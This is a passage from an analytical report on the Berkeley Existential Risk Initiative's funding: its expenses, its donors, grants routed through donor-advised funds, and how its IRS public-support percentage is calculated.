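### BERI without MATS

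BERI's 2024 expenses were $7.57 million, or $4.35 million without MATS. The lower figure is a better baseline for judging BERI's later growth, though some MATS money still passed through BERI after 2024. MATS records another $450,000 from BERI on 5 March 2025, which BERI should report as a grant on its 2025 return.

By April 2026 BERI was supporting more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, about three times the 37 university groups it supported in early 2024. The two counts may not be comparable, because one group can have several collaborations and BERI now also sponsors projects outside universities.

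BERI's only financial figure for 2025, "$8.26M in grants", more likely refers to grants it received than grants it made. It gave only $2.54 million in 2024, including the MATS transfer, so giving $8.26 million in 2025 would have more than tripled its grantmaking. If BERI did receive $8.26 million, it raised more in 2025 than in any year since 2017, even though MATS had left. Some of that money may have been for sponsored projects that could also leave.

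The core team remained small. In its 2026 advertisement for a deputy director, BERI called itself a "lean team" and expected to add several staff within twelve months. The deputy would manage project budgets, contracts, tax filings and international payments, and spend about 35% of their time directly helping collaborators. BERI wrote that a larger organisation would split the job into five or six roles. The salary was $110,000 to $150,000.

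## Who gave BERI its money, and how much can be traced?

The public copy of Schedule B in BERI's returns omits donors' names. Other records show that Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave most of the money BERI received up to mid-2022, and grants listed in the returns of other charities and foundations make up 84% of its contributions from 2020 to 2024. Nearly all of that grant money came through charities that hold donor-advised funds, so it is often unclear who chose to support BERI.

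### What BERI has disclosed

BERI's public donor list names only donors who have given explicit permission and combines the rest into yearly totals. Many donors did not reply or were never asked. BERI designed the list to show who its supporters are rather than to be technically accurate, so an entry may name the adviser of a donor-advised fund or the person who controls a foundation. Tax returns name the legal donor, so the two records are hard to compare.

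In July 2022 Bernath, posting as sawyer (2022), added totals by donor to the EA Forum's page on BERI:

| Donor | Given by July 2022 ($) |
|---|---:|
| Jaan Tallinn | over 7 million |
| Open Philanthropy | over 3.3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | over 1.6 million |
| Future Fund | 100,000 |
| All others | about 5 million |

These amounts add up to about $17 million, of which the four named donors gave about 70%. The total is plausible for mid-2022, since BERI's revenue was $15.6 million through the end of 2021 and another $6.9 million in 2022.

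Tallinn's share is probably larger than the table suggests, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which took over much of BERI's grantmaking, also distributes his money. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration* lists Tallinn as the source of a $333,000 grant from the fund's first round of 2021 for BERI's work with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). If all the fund's money for BERI came from Tallinn, he had provided over $8.6 million, about half of everything BERI had received.

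### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announces many of its grants individually. The grants in this table come from Open Philanthropy's own pages and copies on Longterm Wiki, except the first, which comes from Timelines Wiki.

| Date | Amount ($) | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| July 2017 | 403,890 | Core staff and work with CHAI |
| November 2019 | 705,000 | Work with CHAI, over two years |
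| January 2020 | 150,000 | General support, to establish new collaborations |
| March 2021 | 210,000 | Stipends for SERI's summer research fellows |
| October 2023 | 70,000 | A larger 2024 cohort for the university programme |
| February 2024 | 713,000 | AI standards and risk management frameworks |
| After January 2020 | 100,000 | General support |
| Date unknown | 30,000 | The Algorithmic Alignment Group, over three years |
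| Date unknown (two grants) | 2,641,368 | MATS |
| **Total** | **5,023,258** | |

The table lacks the amounts of Open Philanthropy's grants to BERI in January 2019 and April 2022. The grants with firm dates before July 2022 total $1.47 million, less than half of the $3.3 million BERI had counted by then. The rest must have come from those two grants, the undated ones or others.

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and other organisations often pay them. Good Ventures, a foundation which acts on those recommendations, lists the $150,000 grant of January 2020 among its awards. But the Good Ventures Foundation's tax returns seem to show no payment to BERI before 2024, so the money may have come from an account at another charity.

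### The givers' own returns

The returns of US charities and foundations list the organisations they fund, so searching them for BERI's name finds many of the gifts that BERI's Schedule B does not disclose. Grantable, a grant-search site, lists 23 such gifts from nine donors between 2020 and 2024 in its profile *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The table compares these gifts, in dollars, with the contributions on BERI's returns.

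| Year | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Founders Pledge | All traced gifts | BERI's contributions | Share traced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 750,200 | 20,000 | 777,723 | 1,947,582 | 40% |
| 2021 | 703,000 | 1,596,000 | 2,339,578 | 2,791,950 | 84% |
| 2022 | 5,165,300 | 318,000 | 5,695,800 | 6,787,681 | 84% |
| 2023 | 4,807,310 | 881,000 | 6,372,868 | 6,874,811 | 93% |
| 2024 | 1,514,060 | 371,000 | 4,456,521 | 4,943,622 | 90% |
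| **Total** | **12,939,870** | **3,186,000** | **19,642,490** | **23,345,646** | **84%** |

The yearly shares are approximate. A donor whose accounting year ends in June may report a gift in a different year than BERI does, and BERI may count a gift when the donor pledges it, before the money arrives. The five-year share is more reliable because most of these differences cancel out.

Timing may also explain why the share for 2020 is so low. Grantable's list starts that year, so it would omit a gift that the giver reported in 2019 and BERI counted in 2020. Open Philanthropy's $705,000 grant of November 2019 could be an example. If BERI had counted it all in 2019, its other contributions that year, including Open Philanthropy's January grant, would have totaled only $155,147.

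Some of the untraced money came from individuals, who do not file public returns. BERI received over $46,000 on Giving Tuesday in December 2020, according to CHAI (2020). Network for Good, which passes on online donations, reported giving BERI only $7,523 for that year.

### Why the legal giver may not be the real donor

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Founders Pledge, National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable all hold donor-advised funds, so their returns list payments to BERI under their own names even when a donor recommended them. National Philanthropic Trust gave BERI $1,979,495, and Vanguard Charitable gave $787,650. Together the four charities gave 96% of the traced money.

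The legal donor of a gift may not be the original source of the money. MATS's donor records show that in 2025 it received money from Coefficient Giving through both National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund apparently used the Silicon Valley foundation too. A payment from that foundation to BERI could therefore have come from either of these two main funders of BERI, or from someone else with an account there.

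The stated purposes of the gifts rarely help trace the money. The Silicon Valley foundation described its gifts to BERI as "Public Safety" in all five years. National Philanthropic Trust used "Human Services" in 2022 and 2023, then "Education" in 2024.

Only about 3% of BERI's contributions from 2020 to 2024 came from organisations whose names probably identify who decided to give the money. The largest of these donors were the Future of Life Institute, which gave $365,000 for BERI's work with CHAI, and the Good Ventures Foundation, which gave $307,000.

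### Matching payments to announced grants

Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, describes its gifts in more detail. It gave $1,596,000 in 2021 for six purposes, including SERI, so that sum may well have included Tallinn's $333,000. In other years it described its gifts as "general support" for named BERI collaborations, the wording used in the title of Tallinn's grant. Founders Pledge was therefore probably a channel for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

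Founders Pledge gave BERI a total of $1,616,000 in 2020 and 2021, which also fits the "over $1.6 million" BERI had counted from the fund by July 2022. The match could be a coincidence, since the fund also used other channels.

In December 2020 CHAI announced that the fund had also donated $247,000 for the BERI-CHAI collaboration, but this grant is harder to trace. Founders Pledge reported giving BERI only $20,000 that year, for work with a centre at Cambridge. The $247,000 may be part of the Silicon Valley foundation's $750,200 for 2020. Founders Pledge may equally have paid it early in 2021, when the BERI-CHAI collaboration was another of its six purposes.

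In one case, both the gift and the spending are visible. Founders Pledge's 2021 gift to BERI was partly for AI governance research by Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart. BERI's return for that year, as Siviq reproduces it, shows BERI paid Trager $160,885 as a research contractor.

Open Philanthropy's February 2024 grant of $713,000 is more than twice what the Good Ventures Foundation gave BERI that year, so the grant probably came through the Silicon Valley foundation or National Philanthropic Trust, each of which gave BERI over $1 million in 2024.

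Records of the same amount don't necessarily refer to the same grant. Open Philanthropy's October 2023 grant and one of the Good Ventures Foundation's 2024 payments were both $70,000, but the grant was for the university programme and the payment was for a dataset on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check.

### Why public support rose from 38% to 87%

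For the test on Schedule A, BERI adds up each donor's gifts over five years and counts them as public support only up to 2% of its total support for the period. From 2017 to 2021, total support was $13,860,694, so the limit was $277,214 per donor. If one person gave $5 million, BERI would count $277,214 and exclude the other $4.7 million.

The limit does not apply to gifts from governments or from other publicly supported charities, which draw their money from many people. Charities that hold donor-advised funds usually qualify. A $5 million gift through one of them counts in full, even if a single person supplied the money and chose the recipient.

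| Period | Gifts ($) | Excluded as above the limit ($) | Public support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017–2021 | 13,850,939 | 8,546,404 | 38% |
| 2018–2022 | 13,086,055 | – | 83% |
| 2019–2023 | 19,541,997 | 2,438,421 | 87% |

To pass the public support test, a charity normally needs to get at least one third of its support from the public. BERI left the percentage on its 2021 return at zero because a new charity does not have to pass in its first five years. The 38% is calculated from the other figures on the schedule. The later percentages come from the 2023 return, as reproduced by Siviq.

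Most of the rise came in one step, when 2017 left the five-year period and 2022 entered it. The effect of losing 2017 can be estimated within a range. BERI received $6,298,374 in gifts from 2018 to 2021, and Grantable traces $3,117,301 of that to public charities, whose gifts are exempt from the limit, so BERI could have excluded at most $3.2 million from those four years. It must have excluded at least $1.0 million, because its exclusions for 2017 to 2021 exceeded its total 2017 gifts by that amount.

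Without 2017, public support for the other four years would be between 49% and 84%, so dropping that year accounts for 11 to 46 percentage points of the 49-point rise.

Donor-advised funds matter at least as much to the latest figure. The Silicon Valley foundation gave BERI $11.4 million from 2020 to 2023. If all of this had come directly from one person, BERI would have had to exclude another $11.0 million, and its public support would have been 31% instead of 87%, below the one-third needed to pass the main test. Each additional large donor behind the payments would add two percentage points, so BERI would also have failed with two such donors and passed narrowly with three. A charity that fails the main test can still qualify with at least 10% if it shows in other ways that it seeks public support.

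The 87% is therefore poor evidence that BERI had found a broad set of donors. The Silicon Valley foundation provided 76% of BERI's contributions in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Its share fell to 31% in 2024, when BERI reported $4,943,622 in contributions and the other charities with donor-advised funds gave more. This may not mean that more people were deciding to fund BERI, since Coefficient Giving has used at least two of those charities.

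### The missing detail about 2017 and 2018

Tallinn's gift of about $5 million in December 2017 was the largest BERI is known to have received that year. Timelines Wiki also lists $403,890 from Open Philanthropy and two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 in December, one from the Casey and Family Foundation and the other anonymous. Early in the year, BERI had asked for another $50,000, of which the Long-Term Future Fund gave $14,838 and the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund gave the rest.

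These gifts total about $5.65 million, but BERI's revenue for 2017 was $8.28 million. More money from Tallinn could explain part of the difference, because at least $2 million of what he had given by July 2022 is undated.

Tallinn probably did not make his $5 million gift through a donor-advised fund. At least $5.4 million of the amount that BERI excluded from public support for 2017 to 2021 must have come from 2017 gifts. BERI's other gifts that year were too small to make up that total, so it must have excluded a large part of Tallinn's. It would not have needed to do so if the legal donor had been a public charity, as it is when a gift comes through a donor-advised fund.

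It is less clear whether he gave cash, shares or cryptocurrency. The answer could explain why Schedule A of the 2021 return shows less money for 2017 and 2018 than BERI originally reported as revenue:

| Year | Revenue ($) | Gifts on the later Schedule A ($) | Investment income on Schedule A ($) | Unexplained ($) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 8,278,780 | 7,552,565 | 109 | 726,106 |
| 2018 | 1,668,068 | 698,695 | 272 | 969,101 |
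| 2019 | 860,570 | 860,147 | 423 | 0 |

One possible cause is a gain on donated assets. A charity records a donated asset at its value on the day of the gift. If the asset's price rises before the charity sells it, the increase counts as revenue but not as a gift, and is left out of Schedule A. Tallinn's gift came in December 2017, so BERI could have sold some of it that month and the rest in 2018. The unexplained amounts total $1.7 million, about a third of the gift's value. A gain of that size would be plausible for cryptocurrency, but there is no direct evidence that he gave any.

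BERI could instead have left out some gifts as "unusual", which Schedule A allows for certain large, unexpected donations. This seems less likely, because Tallinn's $5 million would have been the obvious gift to leave out, and the $7.55 million total for 2017 is so large that it must include most of that gift. BERI would also have needed to leave out other gifts in two consecutive years.

A third possibility is that BERI corrected its contribution figures after filing the original returns. Those returns have separate lines for contributions and gains on asset sales, so they should show which explanation is right. BERI's audited statements could confirm the answer for 2017, but it lists none for 2018, the year with the larger discrepancy.
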